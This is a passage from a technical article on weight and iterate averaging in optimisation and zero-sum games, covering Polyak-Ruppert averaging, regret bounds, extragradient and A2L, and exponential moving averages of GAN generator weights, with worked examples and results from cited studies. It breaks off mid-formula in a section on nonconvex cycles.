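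The usual step sizes are proportional to t^(-γ), with γ between ½ and 1. The remainder sets the upper limit. A step size ηₜ leaves the iterate at a distance of order √ηₜ from the solution, so the remainder is of order 1/(t·√ηₜ), or t^(γ/2 − 1). This is smaller than the noise term t^(-1/2) when γ < 1 and the same size when γ = 1. Butyrin and colleagues express the same condition by requiring the relative change in step size between steps to be small compared with the contraction toward the solution.

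They also bounded the normal approximation's largest error in the probability of any convex region. This error is of order t^(γ−1), with a matching lower bound, so the best choice in the linear case is γ = ½, which gives an error of order t^(-1/2).

### The same algebra on the game xy

The theorem also requires stability, meaning that every eigenvalue of A has a positive real part. Since A is minus the Jacobian of the update direction, the dynamics must pull inward in every direction. Rotation is allowed, so if the Jacobian has eigenvalues −0.1 ± i, the dynamics spiral inward and the theorem applies, at least when the game is linear. The game xy has eigenvalues ±i and no inward pull, so the theorem doesn't apply.

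The rearrangement still works, because it never used stability. For simultaneous GDA on xy without noise, sₜ₊₁ = sₜ + iη·sₜ, and averaging gives

mₜ = (sₜ − s₀)/(iηt).

The average's distance from the equilibrium now depends on how far sₜ is from s₀. In continuous time the state stays on a circle of radius r, so sₜ and s₀ are never more than 2r apart, and the average after time T is within 2r/T of the equilibrium. After each complete lap, the average is exactly at the equilibrium. Alternating GDA also has a bounded orbit, so its average approaches the equilibrium at a rate of 1/t.

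Simultaneous GDA with a constant step is different, because |sₜ| grows like (1 + η²)^(t/2), and dividing by ηt can't keep up with exponential growth. These are the distances from the equilibrium, starting from (1, 0):

| Steps | Simultaneous, η = 0.1: last iterate | Simultaneous, η = 0.1: average | Alternating, η = 0.1: average, at most | Simultaneous, η = 1/√T: average, at most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
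| 100 | 1.64 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 145 | 1.4 | 0.020 | 0.084 |
| 2,000 | 20,959 | 105 | 0.010 | 0.059 |

Averaging the diverging run reduces its distance from the equilibrium by a factor of ηt, but the average still diverges. The average is closest after about 2/η² steps, at a distance of around 1.4η, and then moves away. Getting closer requires a smaller step size and a longer run.

The rule η ≈ 1/√T, where T is the planned number of steps, keeps the growth factor over the whole run at or below √e ≈ 1.65, and the average ends within 2.65/√T of the equilibrium. The drawbacks are a slower rate, 1/√T instead of 1/T, and having to fix T in advance.

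Shrinking steps avoid the second problem. With η proportional to t^(-γ) and γ strictly between ½ and 1, the squared steps have a finite sum, so the orbit stays bounded and the uniform average shrinks like t^(γ−1). The average therefore converges on xy with Polyak and Ruppert's own schedule, with or without gradient noise. But the rest of their theorem fails. What remains of the orbit in the average is larger than the averaged noise, so the average loses both the 1/√t rate and the normal limit.

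### Regret divided by time

The result for games needs no inward pull either. Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire developed it in the 1990s, first in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting* (1996) and then in *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights* (1999). In a zero-sum game where x minimises L and y maximises it, the players' regrets after T rounds, each measured against that player's best single fixed strategy, are

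regret of x = Σ L(xₜ, yₜ) − (min over x′ of Σ L(x′, yₜ)),
regret of y = (max over y′ of Σ L(xₜ, y′)) − Σ L(xₜ, yₜ).

Add them. The payoffs of the actual play, Σ L(xₜ, yₜ), cancel, because one player's loss is the other's gain. What is left is

(max over y′ of Σ L(xₜ, y′)) − (min over x′ of Σ L(x′, yₜ)).

If L is linear in each player's strategy, then Σ L(xₜ, y′) is T times L(x̄, y′), where x̄ is the average of x's strategies, and the same goes for ȳ. The expression is therefore T times the duality gap at (x̄, ȳ), so

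duality gap of the average play = (regret of x + regret of y)/T.

This equality holds regardless of how the strategies were produced. Even if they cycle or move chaotically, the average play approaches equilibrium as long as both regrets grow more slowly than T. If L is convex in x and concave in y but not linear, the equality becomes an upper bound on the gap.

On xy, with the comparison strategies x′ and y′ limited to between −1 and 1, the duality gap of the average is |x̄| + |ȳ|. On a circular orbit this is at most 2√2·r/T, so the two players' total regret never exceeds 2√2·r, however long they circle. (Constant regret sounds like good play. The players do well on average because each of them spends half of every lap exploiting the other.)

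The problem is now to find learning rules with low regret. Freund and Schapire used multiplicative weights, which gives every move a weight, reduces that weight more the more the move would have lost, and plays moves in proportion to their weights. Against an opponent who best-responds in every round, in a game with n rows and losses between 0 and 1, the duality gap of the averages is at most √(2·ln n/T) + (ln n)/T after T rounds. After 10,000 rounds, that is 0.022 for 10 rows and only 0.054 for a million rows. Shapiro's bound for fictitious play gets worse very quickly as the table grows. Freund and Schapire's argument also proves von Neumann's minimax theorem, that the value of the game is the same whichever player moves first.

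Against an adversary who can choose any sequence of payoffs, no learning rule can guarantee regret below the order of √T, which gives a rate of 1/√T after dividing by T. Two players who both use a suitable rule can do better, because each one's behaviour is predictable to the other. One such rule, optimistic multiplicative weights, counts the most recent payoffs twice, as a guess about the next round. When both players use it, their total regret stays below a constant, and the gap of the average falls like 1/T. For two players with 10 moves each and a step size of ½, the bound on the gap after 1,000 rounds is 0.009.

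### Is the average better than the last iterate?

Some methods do converge in the last iterate. The extragradient method, which Galina Korpelevich published in 1976, computes a trial step, measures the gradient at the trial point, and then applies that gradient from the original point:

trial point = sₜ + η·v(sₜ), sₜ₊₁ = sₜ + η·v(trial point).

On xy the trial point is (1 + iη)·sₜ, so the full update is sₜ₊₁ = (1 + iη − η²)·sₜ. The look-ahead step adds the term −η², which points toward the equilibrium. Each update multiplies the squared distance to the equilibrium by 1 − η² + η⁴, so for η = 0.1 the state is 0.007 from the equilibrium after 1,000 steps.

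On that game the last iterate is clearly fine. But this is one game, and the rate depends on how strongly the players interact. Golowich, Pattathil and colleagues (2020), in *Last Iterate is Slower than Averaged Iterate*, proved that if one asks for a guarantee over all smooth convex-concave games, extragradient's last iterate has a duality gap of order 1/√T, while its average has a gap of order 1/T. (A bilinear game on the whole plane has an infinite gap everywhere except at the equilibrium, so they let the players deviate only within a ball around it.)

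The lower bound already holds for bilinear games. Take L = ν·xy, where ν is the strength of the interaction. Each step shrinks the squared distance to the equilibrium by a fraction of about η²ν². If ν = 1/(η√T), the distance after T steps is still about 60% of its starting value. The last iterate's gap is roughly ν times this distance, which is of order 1/√T. The average is within about 2/(ηνT) of the equilibrium, and multiplying by ν gives a gap of order 1/T.

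For η = 0.1 and T = 10,000, the hard game has ν = 0.1. If the iterates start at distance 1 and deviations are limited to the same distance, the last iterate has a gap of at least 0.06, and the average has a gap of at most 0.0023.

Golowich and colleagues proved the lower bound for a class of methods that compute the next iterate from the current one by the same rule at every step. Adding more trial steps helps only by a constant factor, and they show separately that a decaying step size doesn't let extragradient beat the bound. Their upper bound for the last iterate also assumes that the game's second derivatives don't change too abruptly. For GANs, which are not convex-concave, they note that few if any guarantees exist for the average, and that in practice the last iterate usually performs reasonably well.

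### Playing the average

A method outside that class, one that uses more of its past, can have a fast last iterate. Some such methods use anchors, while Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, have the players play the running average itself. In their reduction, called A2L, each player runs any learning rule privately. In round t:

1. The private rule proposes a strategy xₜ.
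2. The player plays the average of all proposals so far.
3. The player sees the payoff of each of its moves against the opponent's strategy, which is also an average.
4. The player works out what the payoffs would have been against the opponent's latest proposal, and gives those to the private rule.

The last step requires linear payoffs, so that the payoffs against an average opponent are the average of the payoffs against each proposal. Multiplying that average by t gives the sum, and subtracting the payoffs recovered in earlier rounds leaves the payoffs against the latest proposal.

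In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the opponent proposes rock in round 1 and paper in round 2. In round 2 it plays the average, half rock and half paper, and against this mix rock, paper and scissors earn −½, ½ and 0. Doubling these payoffs gives −1, 1 and 0. Subtracting the round 1 payoffs against rock, which were 0, 1 and −1, gives −1, 0 and 1, the payoffs against paper. The private rules therefore receive the same information as if they were playing each other directly, so they make the same proposals, and the strategy played in each round is the average of the original run's strategies up to that round.

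With optimistic multiplicative weights as the private rule, the last iterate has a gap of order (log d)/T, where d is the larger of the two players' numbers of moves. This guarantee holds in every round. A guarantee for the last round alone would be trivial, because the players could run any rule for T − 1 rounds and then play its average.

A2L requires the payoff to be linear in the opponent's strategy. Suppose the payoff is the square of that strategy, and the opponent proposes 0 and then 1. The opponent plays the average, ½, so the payoff is ¼. The recovery step doubles this and subtracts the earlier payoff of 0, which gives ½, but the payoff against the latest proposal is 1. Cai and colleagues list the linearity requirement as a limitation, since extragradient handles general convex-concave games and A2L doesn't. A neural network's loss is far from linear in its weights, so A2L doesn't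 carry over to GAN parameters. Both players must also use A2L, because the recovery step assumes that the opponent is playing an average too.

Recovering payoffs by subtraction also amplifies noise, because it multiplies the measurement error by t. This is a problem when a player sees only the payoff of the move it made. Cai and colleagues handle that case by holding the strategy fixed for a block of rounds, with length proportional to t⁴, and estimating the payoffs from the samples. The gap after t blocks is of order 1/t (up to logarithms), but t blocks take about t⁵ rounds, so the gap shrinks only as T^(-1/5) over T rounds.

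### Algorithms that don't forget

Without the reduction, the last iterate of optimistic multiplicative weights can converge arbitrarily slowly, even though the average iterate converges fast. Yang Cai, Gabriele Farina and colleagues proved this in their 2024 paper *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms*. If a game has a unique equilibrium, the last iterate eventually converges to it, but no single rate holds for all games.

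The rule can be slow to adapt because its state is the sum of all past payoffs. Suppose a move has fallen 100 points behind the leader. With η = 0.5, its weight relative to the leader is e^(-50), which is effectively zero. If the opponent changes and the move starts earning 0.1 more than the leader per round, the player takes about 1,000 rounds to use it as often as the leader. A gradient method that steps and then returns to the nearest valid mixed strategy sets the move's probability to zero and discards the rest of the deficit, so the move comes back as soon as it starts earning more. Fictitious play also depends on the sum of all past payoffs, which is why its cycles in rock-paper-scissors get longer and longer.

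"Forgetful" here applies to rules that play their current best guess directly. A2L with optimistic multiplicative weights is not forgetful and still has a fast last iterate, so the 2024 theorem can't extend to rules that play an average. The two results are consistent, but the word "requires" in the title should be limited to rules that play their current best guess directly.

### Noisy gradients in games

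Most of the game results above assume exact gradients. Simultaneous GDA on xy can tolerate noisy gradients if the step size is near 1/√T. The expected squared distance from the equilibrium after T steps is then at most e·r² + (e − 1)·σ², which doesn't grow with T. The error of the average is still of order 1/√T.

With noise, the last iterate of extragradient on xy ends up wandering at a distance of about σ from the equilibrium. Each step removes a fraction of about η² of the squared distance, while the noise adds about η²σ², so the two effects balance when the squared distance is about σ². Both effects scale with η², so a smaller constant step doesn't bring the iterate any closer and only makes it take longer to reach that distance.

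Averaging does bring it closer. Rearranging the update as before shows that the error of the average is at most about

|sₜ − s₀|/(ηt) + σ/√t.

The second term is the Polyak-Ruppert noise term. The first depends on the starting point and can dominate for a long time if the players start far from the equilibrium. Restarting deals with this. The algorithm runs for a while, moves the players to the average, discards the history and begins again.

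With a starting distance of 100, σ = 1, η = 0.1 and 10,000 steps, a single uniform average ends about 0.1 from the equilibrium, and nearly all of that error is left over from the start. Restarting after each of the first three blocks of 100 steps cuts the starting distance to below 1. Averaging the remaining 9,700 steps then leaves an error of about 0.01, nearly all of it unavoidable noise. Li, Yu and colleagues analysed averaging with restarts for stochastic bilinear games in general. They proved that with a constant step the last iterate of stochastic extragradient reaches only a neighbourhood of the equilibrium, that the average converges to the equilibrium itself, and that scheduled restarts improve the rate.

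These games are linear, and curvature adds an error that averaging can't remove. Suppose the average update direction is −(u + κu²), which is zero at u = 0. Once the iterates reach a steady distribution, the mean of u + κu² must be zero, so the mean of u is −κ times the mean of u². With a constant step, the mean of u² is about ησ²/2, so the average converges to about −κησ²/2 instead of 0. For κ = 0.2, η = 0.1 and σ = 1, that is about −0.01. The averaged noise is also about 0.01 after 10,000 steps but only about 0.001 after a million, so from then on nearly all of the error is bias. Because the bias is roughly proportional to η, running twice, with steps η and 2η, and subtracting the second average from twice the first removes most of the bias.

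With steps proportional to t^(-a), the bias fades. *Gaussian Approximation in Wasserstein-p* (2026) uses this curved function to prove that the distance between the scaled error of the average and its normal limit is at least of order t^(1/2−a) + t^(a−1). The first term comes from the curvature and the second from the covariance. The best exponent is therefore a = ¾, where both terms are t^(-1/4). This rate is slower than the t^(-1/2) that Butyrin and colleagues obtained for linear problems, and it requires smaller steps than their γ = ½.

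Averaging can also make rare large errors more likely. *Concentration of General Stochastic Approximation Under Heavy-Tailed Markovian Noise* (2026) compares the averaged iterate with the last iterate of a method whose steps shrink like 1/t. The average has the lowest possible variance in the limit, but its squared error has a much heavier tail, especially when some random steps push the state away from the solution even though the steps contract on average. The paper concludes that averaging may be the wrong choice in that setting.

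## What does a moving average of the weights do to a cycling GAN?

People who train GANs commonly average the generator's weights, but they rarely use the uniform average that the guarantees above mostly cover. Instead, they keep an exponential moving average (EMA) of the weights in a second copy of the generator, which doesn't affect training. When training ends, they discard the live generator and generate images from the copy.

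*Self-Distilling Generative Adversarial Networks* (Nowinowski and Krawiec, 2026) traces the use of an EMA of generator weights to *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* (Karras et al., 2017). Karras's group did not decay the learning rate, so that the generator would stay responsive. The generator's weights therefore kept fluctuating, which caused visible artifacts that the group smoothed out with the EMA. BigGAN and the StyleGAN series later adopted the technique.

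The exponential moving average (EMA) of the weights has outlasted most of the other GAN tricks of that period. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* aims to show that a GAN with a good loss needs no tricks. It removes ten features from StyleGAN2 and switches to a loss that it proves locally convergent, but it keeps StyleGAN2's EMA decay length. *EMBER-2* (2025), a GAN that predicts ordinary matter in the universe from dark matter, also takes its results from the averaged model. Nowinowski and Krawiec report only EMA generators, even for their baselines.

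How far back the moving average reaches varies a lot between models. Nowinowski and Krawiec ran ProjectedGAN, a 2021 model, with its default half-life of 20,000 training images. At their batch size of 64, that is about 310 steps, or β ≈ 0.998. A decay of β = 0.9999, another common choice, has a half-life of about 6,900 steps.

### The orbit that remains

Suppose the state moves around a circle by η radians per step, which is very nearly what alternating GDA does on xy when η is small. Then sₜ₋₁ = e^(−iη)·sₜ. Once the starting point has faded from the average, the EMA is a fixed multiple of the current state, mₜ = c·sₜ. Putting this into mₜ = β·mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)·sₜ gives

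c = (1 − β)/(1 − β·e^(−iη)), so |c| = (1 − β)/|1 − β·e^(iη)|.

The EMA therefore goes around the equilibrium at the same speed as the players, on a circle |c| times the size, and it never settles. For η = 0.01, where a lap takes about 628 steps:

| β | Memory, 1/(1 − β) | Radius of the EMA's orbit | Steps until the starting point's weight is below 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 1.00 | 44 |
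| 0.99 | 100 steps | 0.71 | 460 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 0.10 | 4,600 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 steps | 0.01 | 46,000 |

Averaging over a small part of a lap shrinks the orbit almost not at all. When the memory is much longer than a lap, the averaged orbit has a radius of about (1 − β)/η, so each extra 9 in β makes the orbit ten times smaller but makes the average take ten times longer to forget its starting point. The uniform average works better on this game. After 10,000 steps it is at most 0.02 from the equilibrium, while an EMA with β = 0.9999 that started at the players' initial position is still about 0.37 away.

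Yazıcı, Foo and colleagues gave the first analysis of this kind in *The Unusual Effectiveness of Averaging in GAN Training* (2018). Working in continuous time, they found a radius of |ln β|/√(1 + ln²β), which is about 0.001 for β = 0.999. Their β is the decay per unit of time, in which the players turn by one radian. With η = 0.01, one unit is 100 steps, so a decay of 0.999 per step is 0.905 per unit, and their formula gives 0.10, as in the table. Using the per-step β in the formula would underestimate the radius here by a factor of 100.

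Gidel and colleagues proved that a wide class of gradient methods, applied to an unconstrained bilinear game with payoff matrix A, splits into independent copies of the game xy with step sizes σᵢη, where the σᵢ are the singular values of A. The EMA shrinks fast cycles more than slow ones. With η = 0.01 and β = 0.9999, it shrinks the cycle for σ = 1 to 1% of its size, but the cycle for σ = 0.01, which takes 63,000 steps per lap, only to 71%.

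### Why an EMA can't rescue a diverging run

Yazıcı and colleagues also looked at general GANs near an equilibrium. Write one training step as sₜ = F(sₜ₋₁). Since sₜ₋₁ can be recovered from two successive averages, the EMA obeys a recursion of its own:

mₜ = β·mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)·F((mₜ₋₁ − β·mₜ₋₂)/(1 − β)).

Their theorem shows that the eigenvalues of this recursion at the equilibrium are those of F's Jacobian J, plus β repeated once for each of the n parameters. The proof factors the determinant that defines the eigenvalues γ into (γ − β)ⁿ·det(γI − J). Intuitively, averaging leaves the eigenvalues of J unchanged because the players don't depend on the average.

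A step is locally stable when all its eigenvalues have absolute value below 1. Because β is below 1, the EMA is stable exactly when the underlying training is stable. EMA therefore can't make simultaneous GDA on xy converge, because that method's eigenvalues have absolute value √(1 + η²). The paper's abstract states that EMA "enhances the stability of general GAN training", but the theorem proves only that EMA preserves stability. EMA can also slow convergence. If training shrinks the error by 0.1% per step and β = 0.9999, the average's error eventually shrinks by only 0.01% per step.

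The eigenvalues determine whether the average converges, but not how far it is from the equilibrium in the meantime. Any practical benefit of EMA must come from reducing that distance.

### What Yazıcı and colleagues measured

Their small experiment used a 4×4 grid of two-dimensional Gaussian clusters. They trained for 40,000 iterations with alternating updates and measured the Wasserstein distance between generated and real points, which is roughly how far one cloud of points has to move to match the other. Each score is the mean of a run's last ten measurements, averaged over five runs. They started the uniform average at iteration 20,000.

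The experiments compared ordinary training with three methods meant to stop the cycling. Optimistic Adam corrects each step with a guess at the next gradient, consensus optimisation penalises the size of both players' gradients, and the zero-centred gradient penalty pushes the discriminator's slope toward zero.

| Training method | No averaging | EMA | Uniform average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 0.0419 | 0.0251 | 0.0274 |
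| Optimistic Adam | 0.0494 | 0.0431 | 0.0525 |
| Consensus optimisation | 0.0286 | 0.0252 | 0.0390 |
| Zero-centred penalty | 0.0363 | 0.0246 | 0.0317 |

EMA improved all four. With EMA, consensus optimisation and the zero-centred penalty did no better than ordinary training on this problem, as the differences were far smaller than the spread between runs. Without averaging, the generator dropped some clusters, recovered them later and lost others. The EMA generator covered the clusters more evenly throughout.

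The image experiments used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images inside an image classifier; lower is better. On CIFAR-10, with an architecture similar to Progressive GAN's and 500,000 iterations, FID was 16.84 without averaging, 12.56 with EMA (β = 0.9999) and 16.59 with a uniform average that started at iteration 100,000. EMA improved both FID and Inception Score in all eight combinations of dataset, architecture and loss. The uniform average improved FID in the six CIFAR-10 settings but worsened it on STL-10 (from 22.33 to 26.11) and ImageNet (from 24.59 to 26.77).

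The reported score for each method is the best of those measured every 10,000 iterations. This probably favours the unaveraged generator, which fluctuates more and so is more likely to score unusually well at some checkpoint by chance. At a fixed stopping time, the gain from EMA may well be larger than reported.

They then varied β in four new runs of the same CIFAR-10 setting:

| β | FID | Inception Score |
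| --- | --- | --- |
| No averaging | 18.14 | 8.09 |
| 0.9 | 17.82 | 8.19 |
| 0.99 | 15.64 | 8.32 |
| 0.999 | 13.77 | 8.69 |
| 0.9999 | 12.91 | 9.05 |

A memory of ten steps does nearly nothing, as on xy, and longer memories help up to the longest one they tried. (The unaveraged score of 18.14, against 16.84 before, gives an idea of the variation between sets of runs.)

A uniform average that began at the first iteration failed outright in this setting. Another test used the update rate κ = α/t, which makes the average cover a fixed fraction, 1/α, of the training so far. Setting α = 1 gives the uniform average. The best score was 13.85 at α = 100, where the average covers roughly the last 1% of the run, compared with 14.55 at α = 10 and 15.60 at α = 10,000. On xy, the uniform average works best because the centre of the orbit doesn't move. In a real GAN, the generator moves to different regions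 of weight space, and averaging weights from different regions produces worse images.

Averaging also changed the images on the face dataset CelebA. As β approached 1, the image from a fixed noise input kept its pose and composition, but gender, hair colour and background could shift. Between iterations 50,000 and 200,000, the live generator's faces from fixed inputs changed attributes often, while the averaged generator's changed slowly. On STL-10 and ImageNet, the scores improved, but the images were mostly unrecognisable and looked about the same. Yazıcı and colleagues suggest that averaging brings the generator closer to the local optimum it is cycling around, which may not be a good one.

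### Gidel and colleagues' averaging experiments

Gidel and colleagues had already proposed averaging for GANs, based on the theory of convex-concave games. They first tested it with noisy gradients on a bilinear game with 1,000 variables per player. The two best methods were averaged alternating gradient steps and averaged extrapolation from the past, a version of extragradient that needs less computation because it reuses the previous gradient for its trial step.

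For CIFAR-10 they tuned each optimiser separately and ran it with five random seeds for 500,000 generator updates. These are the FID scores for a residual network trained with a Wasserstein loss and a gradient penalty, with β = 0.9999 for the EMA:

| Optimiser | No averaging | Uniform average | EMA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simultaneous Adam | 23.74 | 26.29 | 21.89 |
| Alternating Adam, 5 discriminator steps | 21.65 | 19.91 | 20.69 |
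| Adam with extrapolation | 19.42 | 18.13 | 16.78 |
| Adam with extrapolation from the past | 19.95 | 22.45 | 17.85 |
| Optimistic Adam | 18.88 | 21.23 | 16.91 |

EMA improved FID for all five optimisers, and the uniform average improved it for only two. But the uniform average had a higher Inception Score than EMA with every optimiser, for instance 8.47 against 8.13 for Adam with extrapolation. The uniformly averaged generators made slightly blurrier images, and Gidel and colleagues suggest that FID is more sensitive to blur.

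EMA had almost no effect in their other setting, a DCGAN trained with clipped discriminator weights. The Inception Score went from 6.05 to 6.08 with simultaneous Adam and from 6.38 to 6.37 with extrapolation. They used the same generator learning rates as for the residual network, but with β = 0.999, which gives a memory ten times shorter. The formula for xy would predict so little effect if a lap took much longer than 1,000 steps, but the network and the loss also differed, so this comparison can't establish that the shorter memory was the cause.

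### Scores then and now

These scores are dated, so they are useful for comparing methods within a paper but not for judging what GANs can do. The two sets also can't be compared with each other, because Yazıcı and colleagues computed FID from 10,000 images and Gidel and colleagues from 50,000, and smaller samples inflate FID. On CIFAR-10, *Revisiting Diffusion Models* (2025) reports an FID between 2.21 and 4.04, depending on the discriminator, for a pretrained diffusion network then trained with a GAN loss alone.

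*Scalable GANs with Transformers* (Hyun, Lee and Heo, 2025) trained a GAN from scratch to an FID of 2.18 on 256×256 ImageNet, where BigGAN had scored 6.95. GANs no longer hold the one-step record on that benchmark, because the method in *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026) reaches 1.29. The adversarial loss is still useful for compressing diffusion models. *ROAD* (2026) uses only this loss to turn the text-to-image model SDXL into a one-step generator with a better FID than its competitors.

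### Rotation, noise or flatter minima?

Yazıcı and colleagues argue that EMA helps because the generator's weights rotate during training and their average sits nearer the centre of the cycle. EMA also improved optimistic Adam, consensus optimisation and the zero-centred penalty, so they conclude that these methods still cycle. That doesn't quite follow, because even if a method removed the rotation completely, minibatch noise would still make the weights wander and EMA would still help.

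Gidel and colleagues' scores fit the noise explanation better. EMA lowered FID by 1.9 and 1.0 points for the two plain versions of Adam, and by 2.0 to 2.6 points for the three optimisers designed to counteract rotation. If EMA worked mainly by cancelling rotation, it should have helped those three less. The plain versions vary a lot between runs (the spread for simultaneous Adam is 2.8 points), so this is suggestive at most.

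An EMA also reduces gradient noise much more when the game rotates, because each disturbance travels around the equilibrium and largely cancels itself in the average. For example, a game with eigenvalues −0.1 ± i has some inward pull as well as rotation. When it is trained with η = 0.01 and gradient noise of size σ, the last iterate stays at a typical distance of 0.23σ from the equilibrium in the long run. An EMA with β = 0.9999 reduces this to 0.007σ, about 31 times less. Without the rotation (an eigenvalue of −0.1), the last iterate's typical distance is about the same, 0.22σ, but the same EMA only reduces it to 0.067σ.

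I think the most plausible explanation is that noise keeps the cycle going and the rotation makes it easy to average away, at least in the real GANs where Berard and colleagues found both rotation and attraction.

Averaging also helps models that minimise a single loss, with no opponent. *Exponential weight averaging as damped harmonic motion* (2023) lists it as common practice for autoregressive models, normalizing flows and diffusion models. Morales-Brotons, Vogels and Hendrikx (2024), in *Exponential Moving Average of Weights in Deep Learning*, measured the effect in image classification, with three runs per setting and a decay equivalent to about 0.9999 per step. EMA raised the test accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 77.6% to 78.6% on CIFAR-100 and from 66.0% to 68.0% on Tiny ImageNet.

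The training curves suggest that the benefit of EMA depends on step size and noise. The EMA model performed best while the learning rate was still fairly high, and its advantage disappeared as the learning rate fell to zero and the weights stopped moving. Resetting the live model to the averaged weights during training didn't help, because noisy updates soon undid the improvement. On a version of CIFAR-100 with about 40% of its labels wrong, EMA reached 65.2% accuracy at a high learning rate, almost ten points above the best unaveraged model, then fell to 55.5% as the learning rate decayed and the network memorised the wrong labels.

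The third explanation is that averaged weights lie in flatter regions of the loss, where small changes to the weights affect the loss less and models are thought to generalise better. Nowinowski and Krawiec cite the classification study for this, but Morales-Brotons and colleagues credit noise reduction and the regularising effect of large steps. Flatness is also an awkward explanation for GANs, since Berard and colleagues found that the generator usually ends at a saddle point of its own loss, not a minimum.

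Two experiments could separate the effects of noise and rotation. One is to increase the batch size, which reduces noise; if EMA's advantage persisted, rotation would be the main cause. The other is to decay the learning rate late in training, because smaller steps reduce the wandering caused by noise but don't stop the rotation. Yazıcı and colleagues ran neither experiment, and the classification results can't replace them because a classifier trains without an opponent and so lacks this rotation.

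## When does averaging the weights fail?

The guarantee for zero-sum games applies to the average of the players' strategies, but an EMA averages network weights. For neural networks, the two averages can give completely different results.

Suppose the real data are the numbers +1 and −1 in equal parts, and the generator has a single parameter, θ, which it always outputs. While the generator outputs +1, the discriminator learns to score +1 low and −1 high, so the generator jumps to −1. The discriminator then reverses its scores and the generator jumps back. The generator spends half its time at each value, and there are two ways to average its history:

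- Keep the old generators and pick one at random for each sample, as Fictitious GAN does. Half of the samples are +1 and half are −1, which matches the data exactly.
- Average the parameter. The mean of +1 and −1 is 0, so the averaged generator outputs 0 every time, and 0 never occurs in the data.

Let the discriminator's payoff be its mean score on real data minus its mean score on generated samples. A discriminator that gives a sample z the score z² has a payoff of 1 − θ². Every discriminator has a payoff of 0 against the mixture, because the mixture and the data are the same distribution. But the z² discriminator has a payoff of 1 against the averaged generator and tells real samples from generated ones without error.

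### What has to be linear

The regret argument requires a payoff that is linear in whatever we average, or at least convex in the minimising player's variable and concave in the maximising player's. The generator above minimises 1 − θ², which is concave in θ, so averaging hurts it. Its payoff averages 0 over the history but is 1 at the averaged θ.

The same payoff is linear in the distribution of generated samples, as in Fictitious GAN's convergence proof. Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues (2020) make this point about GANs in general in *A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games*. The payoff is convex-concave in the generator's distribution and the discriminator's function, but not in the weights. Averaging two generators in this sense means mixing their samples, and averaging two discriminators means taking the mean of their scores on each sample.

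Whether averaging works also depends on what the discriminator can detect. If the discriminator were linear, scoring z as ψ·z, its payoff would be −ψθ, which is the game xy up to a sign. This payoff is linear in θ, so the average θ = 0 would be an equilibrium and the guarantee would hold. The samples would still be wrong, because a linear discriminator can only detect a difference in means, and the data also have mean 0.

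Mixtures are the safe option, but they require storing and running several networks. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (2017) proves that a fairly small mixture of generators and discriminators is enough for an approximate equilibrium. Its method, MIX+GAN, trains several of each at once and learns how often to use each one. Some members' probabilities shrank during training, so the method adds a term that keeps the probabilities closer to equal.

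A single larger network can also represent a mixture. In the two-point example, give the generator a random input u, uniform between 0 and 1, and have it output −1 when u is below ½ and +1 when u is above ½, with a steep ramp in between. A ramp of slope 1,000 is 0.002 wide, so 0.2% of samples fall between the two values. Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues prove a general version for generators with one-dimensional noise and ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged). The size of the combined network grows in proportion to the number of generators in the mixture.

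In *A mean-field analysis of two-player zero-sum games* (2020), mixtures of small generators learned an eight-cluster toy dataset in fewer generator updates than a single small generator, with each member specialising in some of the clusters. When the generators had more parameters than they needed, a single one did about as well as a mixture, which may be why practitioners rarely need explicit mixtures.

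### Why averaged weights usually work

Averaging the weights approximates a mixture well when the iterates are close together. Suppose the generator swings between c + δ and c − δ. The mean of the score z² over the two outputs is c² + δ², while the score of the averaged output is c², so the error is δ². That is 1 for the swing above and 0.01 for a swing a tenth as large. For any smooth score, the error shrinks with the square of the swing.

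A real network is also nonlinear in its weights. *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization* (2018) gives the standard argument for why this often doesn't matter. Let w̄ be the average of several weight vectors and Δⱼ the difference between the j-th one and w̄. To first order, network j's output differs from the output at w̄ by the gradient at w̄ times Δⱼ. The Δⱼ sum to zero, so these differences cancel when we average the outputs. Averaging the weights therefore matches averaging the outputs up to second-order terms, even though the individual networks differ from one another to first order.

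The same paper tested this on an image classifier trained on CIFAR-100. The norm of the difference between the predicted probabilities of successive networks was 0.126 on average. Between the averaged-weight model's probabilities and the averaged predictions it was 0.079, which is 63% as large, so the second-order terms were not negligible.

Averaging can fail even when a generator is exactly linear in its weights, as the two-point generator shows. For each noise input, averaging the weights of a linear generator produces the pixel-by-pixel mean of the images that the past generators would have made. The iterates must therefore map each noise input to nearly the same image, because the mean of very different images, such as a face and a landscape, is not a realistic image. This pixel averaging might also explain the slight blur that Gidel, Berard and colleagues saw in their uniformly averaged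 generators.

The most direct evidence comes from *GAN Cocktail* (2021), which merges GANs trained on different kinds of image. Averaging the weights of two unrelated generators gave images with no recognisable structure, while averaging two generators descended from the same network gave a meaningful mix. The paper suggests that EMA works for the same reason, since all the iterates in a training run descend from the same network. However, the uniform average that began at the first iteration on CIFAR-10 failed even though its iterates all came from one run, so common ancestry can't be sufficient, and the iterates also have to be close enough together.

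Other evidence comes from models trained without an opponent. Morales-Brotons and colleagues found that an EMA of a classifier's weights can replace the last phase of learning-rate decay, as one would expect if late iterates scatter around a single point. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) constructed a path of models for NanoCLIP, a small model that matches images with text, and checked twenty points between each pair of neighbours. The maximum training loss rose by less than 5.3%. Neither study examined the late iterates of a GAN. A direct test would compare samples from a pool of late generators with samples from their averaged weights.

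### Cycles that contain no solution

So far the trouble has been with what we average. In nonconvex games the cycle itself can also be in the wrong place. Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020), in *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms*, show this with a small change to the game xy:

L = xy + ε·(½y² − ¼y⁴),

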